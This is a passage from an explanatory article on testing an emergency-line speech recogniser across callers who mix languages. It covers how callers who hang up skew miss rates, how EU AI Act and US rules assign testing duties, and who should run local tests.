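If the operator used only the higher limit, it would usually fail to notice within three months that the miss rate had risen to 5%. If it used only the lower limit, it would suspend good software in about one out of every five quarters.

### Callers who give up

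All these counts can look better when the service gets worse, because people who give up often drop out of the data. In these invented figures, 100 mixed-language callers have an emergency each quarter. The supplier then changes the software to ask callers to repeat anything it recognizes with low confidence.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up before finishing | 30 | 45 |
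| Finish, and the software flags the call | 65 | 53 |
| Finish, and the software misses the emergency | 5 | 2 |
| Miss rate among finished calls | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of all 100 not flagged | 35% | 47% |

The supplier can report that it has halved the miss rate, although 12 more people with an emergency went unflagged.

Some callers will later stop ringing. City A's results gave a miss rate of 6.5% for a line where 40% of emergency callers mix languages. If a quarter of emergency calls disappear and that share drops to 30%, the rate falls to 5.6%, even though the software hasn't changed. Mukundan and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where employers see only how the people they hired perform. They advise monitoring who a system excludes and whose outcomes go into later training data. A recogniser retrained on completed calls would learn mostly from callers whose speech it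 already recognised.

To find the missing callers, the operator can have a nurse ring back people who hung up, since the phone system records their numbers. Ambulance and hospital records may show emergencies among people who had tried the line. The operator can also compare each group's share of calls with its share of city B's population, and ask local clinics why a group has stopped ringing.

### What the law requires now

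Part of this work will become a legal duty in Europe, but most of those duties don't apply yet. The EU AI Act's main testing requirements are for high-risk systems, which include software for sorting emergency calls and patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

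The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026, with American ones for comparison.

| Rule | Force | What it asks for | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Training and test data that represent the intended users and fit the place and setting | Provider |
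| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Instructions that state accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, with the figures in the instructions | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Following the instructions, monitoring the system and reporting risks | Deployer |
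| NIST framework, MEASURE 2.5 | Voluntary | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far this extends beyond the conditions of development | Developer or deployer |
| US rules on changes to cleared medical devices | Binding | A new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use | Manufacturer |
| US guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Advice | A description of future changes, the tests for each and their likely effects | Manufacturer |

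Under Article 42 of the AI Act, if a provider trained and tested a system on data from the setting where people will use it, the law presumes that the data meet the part of Article 10 that requires them to fit that setting. The postponement doesn't cover Article 42, but the presumption has little practical effect until Article 10 applies. The presumption covers only the data, so a supplier could test on calls from city B, find that the software missed half the emergencies, and still benefit from it. The supplier would then have to answer for the misses under Article 15.

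How much data a test needs to be representative is still an open question. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

The rules for older software leave a larger gap. A supplier that lawfully put a type and model on the market before the new duties start can keep selling that same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on the design, not on who uses the system. A private operator could therefore move unchanged software from city A to city B without triggering the new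 duties, even though that move may matter more to a safety claim than an update would.

The 2026 amendments also let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, but don't require them to look for bias. The operator may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data afterwards and can't give other parties access to it, so it would have to do this part of the analysis itself.

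In the United States, NIST's framework is voluntary. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the guidance for MEASURE 2.5 recommends recording assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions it was tested in.

Medical device law is stricter, if the software counts as a device. To approve the highest-risk devices on foreign data alone, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, among other conditions, that the data apply to American patients and medical practice. This rule is binding, but most AI devices reach the market by another route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

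Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to its software. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can retrain the software within the plan's limits without a new application. The agency's guidance from December 2024 explains what the plan should contain, and a draft from January 2025 recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients. Neither document is binding. Even with an authorised plan, the operator would still have to check the retrained version on its own callers.

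### Who has to run the test

Mukundan and colleagues want providers to supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails, and deployers to justify using it in their own setting. They recommend an independent assessor where errors could be severe. For the health line, the supplier would provide results by accent and language, and the operator would run the local test.

The AI Act gives the deployer less to do, mainly following the instructions and monitoring, because the provider has to do the testing. This works if the supplier's instructions name city B's callers as intended users. If they mention only "adult callers", the supplier can argue that it tested adults, and the operator can argue that the supplier never excluded people who mix languages. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether using unchanged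 software on a new population could ever count as a modification.

Responsibility is even harder to establish when the operator builds its own line from a general voice assistant. The operator may then become the provider. The amended rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the original developer to share known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing. But a developer that has clearly said its product must not be turned into a high-risk system doesn't have to help. A separate duty to agree in writing on information and access doesn't apply to most components published under free, open-source licences. An operator that builds on such a product may have to find its failures without the developer's help.

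The contract should therefore specify who tests each group of callers, who pays, how much notice the supplier gives before an update, and who can switch the software off. If the contract does not assign the testing, the operator should run the local test. Its nurses ring the callers back, so it can best find out which emergencies the software missed.
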